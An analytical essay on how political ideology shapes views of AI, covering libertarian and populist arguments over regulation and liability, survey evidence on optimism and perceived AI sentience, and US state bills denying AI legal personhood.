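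Thierer also thinks some officials can know enough to oversee AI. In written testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of the most advanced models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. His argument for federal over state regulators is hard to reconcile with the view that no regulator can judge a new technology.

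### Who gains from rules

Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. According to Fortune (2023), he divides Prohibition's supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, and "Bootleggers", who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. In his view, some people are sincerely worried about AI too, but others would profit from the rules they ask for. Thierer makes a similar argument about paperwork, quoting government technology expert Jennifer Pahlka's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because people with resources can get through it and others cannot.

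Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but that did not prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol. Deregulation can also have supporters who stand to profit. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and he set out the theory in an interview with one of his partners on a podcast the firm sponsors. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* asks whether accelerationists like him deserve trust when so much is at stake. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

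Large companies can also come to dominate AI without help from regulators. Thierer himself testified that AI has strong economies of scale and network effects, so systems become more effective and valuable as more people use them. Markets like that often end up with a few dominant firms. Legislators can also spare start-ups the paperwork by applying a law only to companies that spend more than a set amount on training a model. This addresses the complaint about small firms, although legislators might later lower the threshold.

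### The danger of state control

Thierer mainly criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that some future technologies could destroy civilisation without much stronger controls. Bostrom's five proposed measures include restricting dangerous information and materials and setting up surveillance that would let authorities stop destructive acts in time.

Thierer replies that no global body could persuade every government to open its laboratories to live monitoring. Useful and harmful robots come from the same basic science, so inspectors would have to watch everyone, and some researchers would abandon useful work. A state able to watch everyone could also control what people say and where they go. Bostrom accepts that the drawbacks are severe but thinks the sacrifice could be worth making to save humanity. Thierer also has little faith in treaties, because the Soviet Union signed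 the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to make them.

Most proposed AI rules require far less than monitoring ordinary people. A government could, for example, make a few companies test their largest models and report the results. In 2023 Thierer doubted that governments could control computing power, because researchers can work on ordinary consumer hardware. But in *Winning the AI Future* (R Street Institute, 2025), he said that the largest American AI firms had already spent $102 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure, and that the total would reach $400 billion by the end of the year. Inspectors can easily find projects on that scale. His doubts are more justified once a developer has published a model, because anyone can then copy it.

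Distrust of the state also gives libertarians reasons for caution about AI. Thierer accepts that precautionary rules may be necessary for pervasive police use of facial recognition, and cites testimony from a Cato researcher on the subject. He says autonomous weapons may also require some precautionary regulation. Yet he wants the American government to have the same AI capabilities as its adversaries, which would give more power to the state he distrusts.

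### Growth against speculative harm

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while everyone else gets the rest. This helps explain why he thinks delay is so harmful. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Thierer notes that heart disease and cancer kill 1.3 million Americans a year. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* describes permissionless innovation as responding to actual problems instead of trying to prevent theoretical ones.

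Bostrom replies that humanity cannot use trial and error for disasters that would leave nobody to learn from them. The disagreement depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a delay would reduce the risk of such a disaster. By a rough calculation, if AI would prevent a tenth of those American deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 130,000 more deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed all 340 million Americans by more than about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,600. If AI could prevent all 1.3 million deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than about 1 in 260.

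The better libertarian reply is that a delay might not reduce the risk at all. Thierer argues that most countries would refuse to pause, so a country that stopped alone could fall behind without making anyone safer. Libertarians can also answer that the reasoning behind a delay would justify almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh the losses from preventing it. Philosophers call giving in to such a threat, however unlikely, "Pascal's mugging", and Broughel's *Rules for Robots* advises policymakers to avoid it. This reply is weaker because 1 in 260 is not a vanishingly small chance, and the cures that AI might produce are a forecast too.

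Andreessen is confident about jobs partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. It implies that people will still have something to sell, but not that they will get a good price for it. If a machine can do a translator's daily work for a dollar, she may have to charge less than that to find customers. Andreessen also argues that technology raises workers' productivity and therefore their wages, as he says it has for 300 years. AI will raise wages this way only if it continues to help workers more than it replaces them.

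### Courts instead of regulators

Thierer, a libertarian who opposes requiring approval for AI in advance, wants states to police harmful uses afterwards under general laws that already apply to everyone. He notes that many of the 441 US federal agencies already oversee AI in their own fields.

Liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, fits Hayek's argument well. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows about its own product to prevent them, and no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. But in testimony from May 2025, Thierer counted "liability threats" among the burdens on small start-ups, which leaves him with fewer ways to explain how victims should be compensated.

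Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. A company that cared only about money would spend up to $50 million on preventing the accident, even though society would benefit from spending up to $5 billion.

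The economist Robin Hanson, who has libertarian leanings, has proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, with damages that rise the more an accident resembles the early stages of an AI escaping control. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers, and developers would pay heavily for near misses. But insurers, like developers, have limited money, and no court could award damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

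### The populist right

Many populists on the American right agree with Andreessen that AI is very powerful but, unlike him, they want it restricted. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, complained in 2025 that opening a nail salon in Washington involved more restrictions than building the most dangerous technologies in history. A libertarian could accept that comparison but conclude that nail salons need fewer rules. In October 2025, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

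Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a conference of national conservatives in September 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. He argued that the way AI was developing hurt working people and strengthened a rich elite.

Libertarians and populists therefore disagree about whom to fear and what technology should serve, as well as about risk. Hawley fears the companies, while Andreessen is worried about officials who block them. Andreessen also lists "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies and celebrates technology as indifferent to nationality and religion, but many populists want it to serve the nation, the family and the faith they grew up in. In early 2025, a group of conservative writers asked the political right to judge technology by that standard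 in a manifesto, *A Future for the Family*. Thierer attacked it in an essay listed on the blog Technology Liberation Front.

Trump has had supporters in both camps, and the populist leaders do not seem to represent his most loyal voters. In the May 2026 poll of his 2024 voters, those who identified with the MAGA movement were less worried about AI and jobs than the others were.

*UK Compass* tested ways of presenting AI policy on 2,911 adults in Britain in December 2025. When regulation was presented as reining in technology billionaires, most supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This was the only message tested that appealed to both Reform and Green voters. The result is stronger evidence that these voters dislike billionaires' power than that they fear AI, since the message was about who controls the technology.

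### Are ordinary libertarians more optimistic?

Andreessen and Thierer are professional advocates, so their optimism is weak evidence about other libertarians. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues' chapter in the British Social Attitudes report is better evidence, although it measures a different kind of libertarian. According to Pressat's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence*, 3,513 UK adults answered the questions between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits by random sampling, not from that year's main British Social Attitudes survey.

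Sippy and colleagues used the survey's two usual scales. NatCen's *Technical details* (2025) lists the statements behind them, which respondents rate from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Five statements place people from left to right, including one that government should redistribute income and another that big business benefits owners at workers' expense. Six place them from libertarian to authoritarian, covering respect for traditional British values, stiffer sentences, the death penalty, teaching children to obey authority, obeying laws that are wrong, and censorship. Each person's score on each scale is the average of their answers, from 1 (most left-wing or most libertarian) to 5 (most right-wing or most authoritarian).

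None of the scale's six statements is about the economy, so a socialist who opposes censorship and the death penalty counts as a libertarian. Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians may like driverless cars because they value consumer choice and market competition, but the scale does not measure support for competition.

The most libertarian third of respondents was not generally more optimistic about AI than the most authoritarian third. Libertarians saw a better balance of benefit over concern for driverless cars and robotic care assistants, but a worse one for police facial recognition, welfare decisions, loan decisions, large language models and mental health chatbots. The two groups did not differ on cancer scans.

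Libertarians were more likely than authoritarians to name speed and efficiency as benefits of large language models (62% compared with 50%), and the gap was the same size for care robots and mental health chatbots. But they were also more worried about unfairness. One in four libertarians feared that police facial recognition would discriminate against some groups, compared with 9% of authoritarians. Here too, people's judgments of AI's capabilities did not match their overall attitudes to it.

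British libertarians were also keener on regulation. Laws that prohibit some uses of AI and guide the rest would make 77% of them more comfortable with the technology, compared with 67% of authoritarians. The gap between left and right was smaller, at 76% to 70%. After controlling for personal traits such as income and education, each one-point move towards the authoritarian end of the scale reduced the odds of choosing this answer by about 19%. Income and digital skills mattered more. For instance, people with basic digital skills had 72% higher odds than people without them.

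The closest British equivalent of an American libertarian is someone who is both right-wing and libertarian. Sippy and colleagues do not report results for this group, but their regressions can be used to estimate them. The table shows how much the net benefit score (from −3 to +3) changes with a one-point move on each scale, holding the other traits constant. The last column adds the two changes.

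| Use of AI | One point further right | One point more libertarian | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.23 |
| Detecting cancer risk | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Loan repayment risk | +0.23 | −0.21 | +0.02 |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Large language models | +0.11 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Welfare eligibility | +0.32 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
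| Police facial recognition | +0.18 | −0.52 | −0.34 |

The two changes largely cancel out, and the average of the last column is close to zero. Values within about 0.1 of zero could easily be due to chance. The estimate also assumes that being right-wing has the same effect on libertarians as on authoritarians, which the researchers did not test. If the estimate is roughly right, right-wing libertarians in Britain are somewhat keener than average on driverless cars and clearly more wary of police facial recognition. This pattern fits distrust of state power better than general faith in technology.

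The American polls discussed so far sort people by party or on a liberal–conservative scale, so they cannot show whether libertarians in the United States are more optimistic about AI. A pollster could find out by asking about both economic and personal freedom in an AI survey. Support for Thierer's policy of permissionless innovation is easier to judge. He said in 2025 that the Trump administration's AI plan generally embraced it, but few of Trump's own voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

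## Who sees a mind in AI: the AIMS surveys

The main American data on whether people think an AI could feel anything come from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. This question is separate from what AI will do to people, which Andreessen and his critics argue about, and polls about AI's abilities don't answer it.

The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023, then another 1,099 between May and July 2023 for a one-off supplement on AI safety. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) pooled the data from all 3,500 people and described the results as the first nationally representative data on sentient AI. The recruiters matched the samples to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, but could not do so on politics because the census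 does not record it.

### Sentience as AIMS defines it

AIMS defines a sentient being for its participants as one that can have good and bad experiences, such as happiness or suffering. A program that could prove theorems but had no such experiences would not count. AIMS defines AI broadly, to include robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future.

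The share of people who said that some existing AI is sentient was 16% in 2021, 18% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The figure hardly changed even though OpenAI released ChatGPT between the first two waves. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) made 93 comparisons between the 2021 and 2023 answers and found significant changes in only nine.

In 2024, 38% of respondents were not sure whether any existing AI is sentient, and 45% said none is. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, the largest group (40%) was unsure. If party leaders ever took opposite sides on the question, they could probably sway these unsure people most easily.

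### Ideology in 2021 and 2023

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed the two main waves together, covering 2,401 people, in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), averaging 3.12. The analysis uses ideology rather than party, so it does not measure differences between parties.

The researchers measured mind perception by asking to what extent current AI can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational, and averaged the four answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Perceived threat was the average agreement with statements that AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Support for bans was the average agreement with global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. For the last measure in the table, participants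 imagined a future in which sentient AI is widespread and said how much it would need people to campaign for its rights.

| Belief | Correlation with conservatism | Share of variation explained | Very conservative compared with very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a mind in current AI (0–100) | −.05 | 0.25% | 4 points lower |
| Perceives AI as a threat (1–7) | +.17 | 2.9% | 1.0 higher |
| Supports bans (1–7) | +.17 | 2.9% | 1.0 higher |
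| Expects a need for AI rights advocacy (1–5) | −.14 | 2.0% | 0.6 lower |

The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the correlation by the spread of answers on the belief, dividing by the spread of ideology, and multiplying by four, the distance between the ends of the ideology scale.

Ideology therefore accounted for almost none of the variation in who saw a mind in AI. It accounted for about 12 times as much of the variation in who felt threatened, but that was still only 3%. This is a correlation of .17, which is what a 17-point gap between two equal halves of the public would produce on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. By the same conversion, the 13-point party gap in concern that Pew found in 2023 is a correlation of about .13. The AIMS result on threat is a little larger and in the same direction, with the right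 more worried.

The link with bans is harder to interpret because two of the three bans concern changes to human beings. A religious conservative might oppose robot-human hybrids without having an opinion on whether software can suffer.

Experience with AI mattered far more than ideology for mind perception. How often people used AI, or read or watched things about it, accounted for 16% of the variation. The tendency to attribute human qualities to machines accounted for 46%, but that measure included questions such as how far the average robot has consciousness, so it largely measures mind perception itself.

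Another weakness of the mind perception score is that it averages thinking and feeling, which could hide political differences. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports which of 14 capacities of large language models people rated alike in the 2023 supplement. Thinking analytically and being rational grouped with being friendly to humans, while having feelings and experiencing emotions formed a separate group. If conservatives rated AI's reasoning slightly higher than liberals did and its feelings slightly lower, the two differences would cancel out in the average. The 2025 analysis gives a correlation only for the average, and it does not relate ideology to the yes-or-no question about whether sentient AI exists.

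### What liberals expected

Advocacy was one of six forecasts about a future with widespread sentient AI. The others were that people would exploit AI for its labour, treat it cruelly and use it as a subject in medical and scientific research; that its welfare would be an important social issue; and that reducing the share of unhappy AIs would be important. Liberal ideology was the only demographic trait that predicted all six, even after the researchers controlled for the other traits, mind perception and threat.

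Liberals expected more need for advocacy, but not mainly because they saw more mind in AI. When the researchers held mind perception and the other traits constant, the standardised link between ideology and the advocacy forecast shrank only from −.14 to −.11. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that liberals rely more on moral values of care and fairness and extend concern more readily to nonhumans. Earlier studies support both ideas, but the AIMS researchers did not test them here.

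Another explanation is that the forecasts reflected people's opinions of other people, because participants said what they thought would happen, not what they would do themselves. A liberal who thinks employers treat delivery drivers badly might expect them to treat a sentient robot badly too, whatever she thinks the robot deserves. Liberals did expect more exploitation and cruelty than conservatives did, although the correlations were weak (−.07 and −.08).

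### The wave of late 2024

When these figures were collected, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, but the party gap in general concern closed soon afterwards. The AIMS wave of November and December 2024 gives some idea of whether the links between ideology and beliefs about AI changed too.

Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much politics contributed to each gap between that year's Ipsos and Prolific samples, after allowing for other traits. That contribution equals the samples' difference in ideology multiplied by ideology's effect, so dividing it by the difference in ideology gives the effect. The Ipsos sample was 0.31 points more conservative. On how well people should treat sentient AI, for example, politics contributed −26.8% of a 0.19-point gap, or −0.05. Dividing −0.05 by 0.31 gives −0.16, so each point towards the conservative end went with a score 0.16 lower.

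| Change in belief per step towards "very conservative" | 2021 and 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Support for bans (1–7) | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| Good treatment of sentient AI (1–7) | not in the analysis | −0.16 |
| Activism for sentient AI (1–7) | not in the analysis | −0.15 |

If answers varied as much in 2024 as in the earlier waves, the margin of error on the 2024 figures is about 0.06 for the seven-point scales and 0.8 for mind perception. The links with threat and bans were therefore too small to distinguish from zero, and the change of sign for mind perception could be due to chance. Conservatives were still clearly less supportive than liberals of treating sentient AI well.

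The two columns are not strictly comparable because the 2024 estimates control for other traits and give equal weight to Prolific's members, who are unusual in ways that politics does not explain. Some of the apparent fall in the link with threat may therefore reflect a different mix of respondents rather than a change in opinion. Still, the fall is consistent with Pew's finding that Republicans grew less worried between 2023 and 2025 while Democrats grew more worried.

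Among people who had an opinion, support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If the link between ideology and support for bans did disappear, the rise probably came mostly from liberals and moderates, but the institute has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

The institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but its latest published results are still from 2024 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). The 2025 wave could show whether conservatives have become less fearful of AI than liberals since Trump returned to office.

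### Caution and moral concern

The 2023 supplement found two clusters of attitudes, which were negatively correlated with each other. People who thought AI might cause human extinction also tended to see it as a threat and to support bans. People who saw more mind in language models tended to care more about how humans treat AI, to trust it and to feel positive emotions such as admiration towards it. Pauketat and colleagues call this a potential trade-off between threat and moral consideration, and they worry that continued news coverage of AI's dangers could make people care less about AI that deserves concern.

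The trade-off is weak, and knowing that someone fears AI is a poor guide to whether they would care about its suffering. In the pooled data from 2021 and 2023, perceived threat accounted for 22% of the variation in support for bans, and mind perception accounted for 26% of the variation in the advocacy forecast. The links between these two clusters were much weaker, with threat accounting for about 3% of the variation in the advocacy forecast and 2% in mind perception.

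Many people want AI to be treated well and also want its development restricted. In the supplement, most of those with an opinion agreed that torturing AI is wrong and that people should treat it with respect. Bans on some kinds of AI and a six-month pause in development also had strong support. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks a sentient AI could suffer terribly has an excellent reason to oppose building one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a moratorium on those grounds. But the typical supporter of bans does not seem to reason this way, because support for bans was slightly lower among people who saw more mind in AI.

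This correlation also doesn't show that fear reduces concern. The second cluster includes trust and admiration, so both clusters may partly measure how much people like AI. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may see it as less dangerous, more likely to have feelings and more deserving of respect, without any of these judgments influencing the others. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what people believe about an AI and measuring their fear and concern.

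The trade-off was partly political in 2021 and 2023, when conservatives leaned towards the cautious cluster and liberals towards the concerned one. The late 2024 estimates suggest that conservatives were still less concerned but had lost most of their extra caution. If so, conservatives no longer combine fear of AI with indifference to its welfare as they did.

### A sentient assistant and an autonomous one

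*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 2,702 Americans recruited on Prolific. Participants read a randomly varied description of Corion, an imaginary smart assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, abandoned its sums and chose to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed contented for a long time. Other participants read that Corion could not turn itself on, or could not feel anything. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

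Participants then said how much of a mind they thought Corion had, how people should treat AI in general, how harmful AI might be and whether they supported the three bans. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some participants read about a Corion that was sentient but not autonomous, or autonomous but not sentient.

| Experiment | Corion described as | Moral consideration | Perceived threat | Support for bans |
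|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomous | Rose | Rose | No change |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentient | Rose on one of two measures | Rose | Rose |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomous | Rose on one of two measures | Rose | No change |
| | Sentient | Rose | No change | Fell |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomous | Rose | Rose | No change |
| | Sentient | Rose | No change | No change |

Describing Corion as sentient mainly raised moral consideration. Describing it as autonomous also raised moral consideration, and it was the only change that raised perceived threat every time. The effect on threat was small, with autonomy accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in the largest experiment. Sentience accounted for about half of the variation in mind perception, compared with 11% for autonomy.

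Sentience may have raised perceived threat in the second experiment because people assumed that an AI with feelings also makes its own decisions. Participants rated the sentient Corion as more autonomous, although the description did not mention autonomy. In the third experiment, the description separately specified whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer raised perceived threat. The researchers also note that ChatGPT had become widely known by the third experiment, which could have changed how people reacted.

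These results do not fit a simple trade-off between fear and moral concern, because the autonomous Corion raised both perceived threat and moral consideration. The two could still trade off in real life, because news stories about danger usually describe AI as hostile, whereas Corion only read about the weather.

None of the experiment's twelve hypotheses concerned politics, so the results do not show whether liberals and conservatives react differently to the same description. Participants in the second, third and fourth experiments were clearly more liberal than the national AIMS sample, averaging between 2.3 and 2.5 on the five-point ideology scale. If conservatives are less willing to extend concern to a sentient AI, the effect on moral consideration may be smaller nationally.

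The distinction still matters for political messages. A campaigner who warns that AI agents are pursuing their own goals is describing autonomy, while one who talks about lonely people and their chatbot companions brings feelings to mind. The experiments suggest that the first message is more likely to frighten people, though neither reliably changed support for bans.

### When people expect AI to be conscious

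Asking people for dates and probabilities measures their beliefs more finely than asking yes-or-no questions. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults on Prolific and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. An AI that saw colours but felt nothing good or bad would have subjective experience but would not be sentient by the AIMS definition.

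| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public's median for 2024 was 5%, but the average was 16% because a minority gave high probabilities. The two groups differed more on whether AI will ever have subjective experience. The public's median probability that it never will was 25%, compared with 10% among researchers.

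Specialists in the subject are more confident that computers could have subjective experience. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields early in 2025, and their median probability that this is possible in principle was 90%. People who choose to study digital minds probably take the possibility more seriously than most, so their estimates are not a neutral benchmark. The experts' median forecast that it would happen by 2100 was 65%, between the public's forecast and the AI researchers'.

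Support for banning such systems was weaker here than in AIMS. In May 2024, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed, so 43% of those who took a side supported a ban. In late 2024, 57% of the Prolific members with an opinion in AIMS supported a global ban on sentient AI. Both samples came from Prolific, so the platform does not explain the difference. The word "sentience", defined in terms of happiness and suffering, may sound more alarming than "subjective experience". The two surveys also placed the question among different topics.

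Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, at a human level. There was no task in the survey for which a majority of the AI researchers thought so. A member of the public who holds this view and then meets a chatbot that seems to be a good therapist can conclude either that it has experiences or that it is not really doing therapy. The second conclusion is close to the autocomplete argument that some left-wing writers make. The survey did not measure which conclusion people would draw.

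Most of the public (59%) thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. But reading vignettes about a sentient assistant did not reliably make people more afraid. People may picture an AI with its own goals when they hear the word "conscious", as participants in the second Corion experiment seem to have done.

Dreksler and colleagues examined whether political views, age, gender, religiosity and use of AI predicted these answers, but reported the results only in the supplement. The paper's main figures describe the public as a whole. Prolific set quotas for political affiliation, so the sample included both parties, but with 825 people, a party gap would have to reach about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance.

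Their review of earlier research also reports that people are more inclined to see a mind in robots that behave sociably, express emotions or look human, and in robots that share their gender, nationality or personality. The review doesn't list political party, but a chatbot that sounded like a fellow Democrat or Republican might likewise seem more conscious to members of that party. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly varying only its politics.

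## Who would give AI legal protection

People who think an AI could suffer may still not want the law to protect it. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans to suppose that a sentient AI existed, so even people who doubt that an AI will ever suffer could say what the law should do. They recruited 1,069 adults through Prolific and excluded eight who got a multiplication question wrong, leaving 1,061.

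Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of nine groups and how much it should. They then said which groups include "at least some 'persons'". Legal personhood is the status that lets something hold rights and duties in law, as a corporation does. They also said which groups should have standing, the right to bring a case, "in at least some possible cases". For both questions, they could reject, lean against, lean towards or accept each group, or choose an answer such as "question unclear". The last two columns of the table count only people who leaned towards or accepted.

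| Group | Law protects it now (0–100) | Law should protect it (0–100) | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People born in the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People outside the country | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
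| People living more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI ranked last on personhood and standing, with about a third of participants endorsing each. But participants wanted about twice as much legal protection for sentient AI as they thought it has now, and slightly more than they wanted for corporations.

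The personhood figure is hard to take literally. Participants could accept if they thought that even one AI might qualify. Yet 9% did not agree that the people of their own country include at least some persons, so the question probably confused some participants. Lawyers use the word "person" more narrowly. Martínez and Winter cite a survey of over 500 American law professors in which just over 6% counted any AI as a person under the law.

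### The gap between liberals and conservatives

Participants also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative". Each step towards the liberal end raised the odds of endorsing personhood for sentient AI by about 10%. If a third of centrists endorsed it, about 40% of strong liberals and 27% of strong conservatives would too. That is a gap of 13 points, though sampling error means the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. The estimated gap between people who called themselves "somewhat" liberal and "somewhat" conservative is only 4 points.

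Liberals also favored legal protection for sentient AI more than conservatives did, but the size of the difference is unclear. The paper reports 47.9 as the effect of politics, but this is probably the average rating among centrists. It cannot be the effect of one step on the political scale, because the six steps from one end to the other would then add up to 288 points on a 100-point rating scale. Judging by the strength of the statistical result and the spread of answers, each step was worth about 2 points, so ratings at the two ends of the political scale differed by roughly 14.

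Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their views on standing. Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion matters less when people decide who may sue. Politics may also have had an effect too small to detect in a sample of this size.

All these questions described an AI that can feel pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence", so the answers are evidence about values rather than about who believes in machine minds. Someone certain that no machine could feel anything might still answer that whatever can suffer deserves protection. But some people probably cannot set their doubts aside and may reject personhood because they find the premise absurd. If conservatives did this more often, part of the gap reflects belief. That part is probably small, since ideology explained almost none of the variation in who saw a mind in current AI in the AIMS surveys.

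In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked about particular rights under a similar assumption. More people agreed than disagreed that an AI with subjective experience should be protected by law and cared for as pets are. They were much less willing to give it autonomy, citizenship or a vote. Support for protecting its welfare was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and close to support for protecting businesses, much as in 2021. The median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, while the public put the chance that any AI had it at the time at 5%.

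### Bills against AI personhood

State legislators have started to decide against legal protection for AI. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, counts nine states that have passed or considered laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The table lists some of the more recent bills.

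| State | Sponsor | What the bill would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Cody Maynard, Republican | Deny AI legal personhood | House passed it 94–2 in March 2026; a Senate committee approved it in April |
| Ohio | Thaddeus Claggett, Republican | Declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri | Mike Moon, Republican | Declare AI non-sentient; stop it from marrying, owning property or managing a company | Senate committee heard it in March 2026 |
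| Washington | Hunter Abell, Republican | Deny legal status to AI, along with weather and other nonhuman things | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Adrielle Camuel, Democrat | Deny AI personhood and stop people using it as a shield from criminal liability | Camuel announced it in September 2026 |

The Missouri details are from *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026), and the Kentucky details are from *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

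Most of the sponsors are Republicans, but Republicans also control all of these legislatures except Washington's, and the majority party's bills are more likely to advance. Oklahoma's vote suggests that Democrats do not object much. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists two House committee votes, with no one opposed in either. Republicans hold about 80 of the House's 101 seats, so at least a dozen Democrats must have voted for the bill on the floor.

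Legislators who want to deny AI legal personhood most often cite liability, a concern that appeals to both parties. If the law treated a self-driving car as a person, its manufacturer might argue that the car was responsible for a crash. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard said he wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI. Evans (2025) writes in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that Claggett's bill would in effect outlaw "the AI did it" as a legal defence. Left-wing critics of technology companies want much the same thing.

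Other motives are more conservative. When someone asked Ohio's sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. Maynard mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, Abell responded with a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". Missouri's *HB 2286* likewise bars personhood for AI, along with land, plants, animals and astronomical objects. Rost concludes that legislators in most of these states did not debate AI consciousness on its own terms.

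Denying AI personhood would not stop a state from protecting it. Animals are not legal persons, but American states still punish cruelty to them. Declaring AI non-sentient is a bigger obstacle, because it removes the main reason to protect it. Rost objects that none of the bills has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. He proposes a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. A later legislature can repeal these laws, so Rost overstates the case when he says they settle the question permanently, but legislators rarely repeal a law that burdens nobody.

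### Will the parties take sides?

In *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (2026), Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, argues that deep disagreement about whether AI is conscious will persist, for three reasons. Nobody can measure consciousness directly. Money, politics and emotion give people opposing incentives. And an AI can behave very much like a human while working quite differently inside, so some people can cite its behaviour as evidence and others its mechanism. He warns of political polarisation, unstable regulation and a greater risk that society gives AI the wrong moral status.

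These are good reasons to expect disagreement, but they don't explain why it would follow party lines. Caviola (2025) argues in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that politicisation is more likely if political factions already disagree about AI rights. They do, though only modestly in Martínez and Winter's data. An earlier essay, *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict*, mentions one possible outcome in which Democrats support AI rights and Republicans oppose them.

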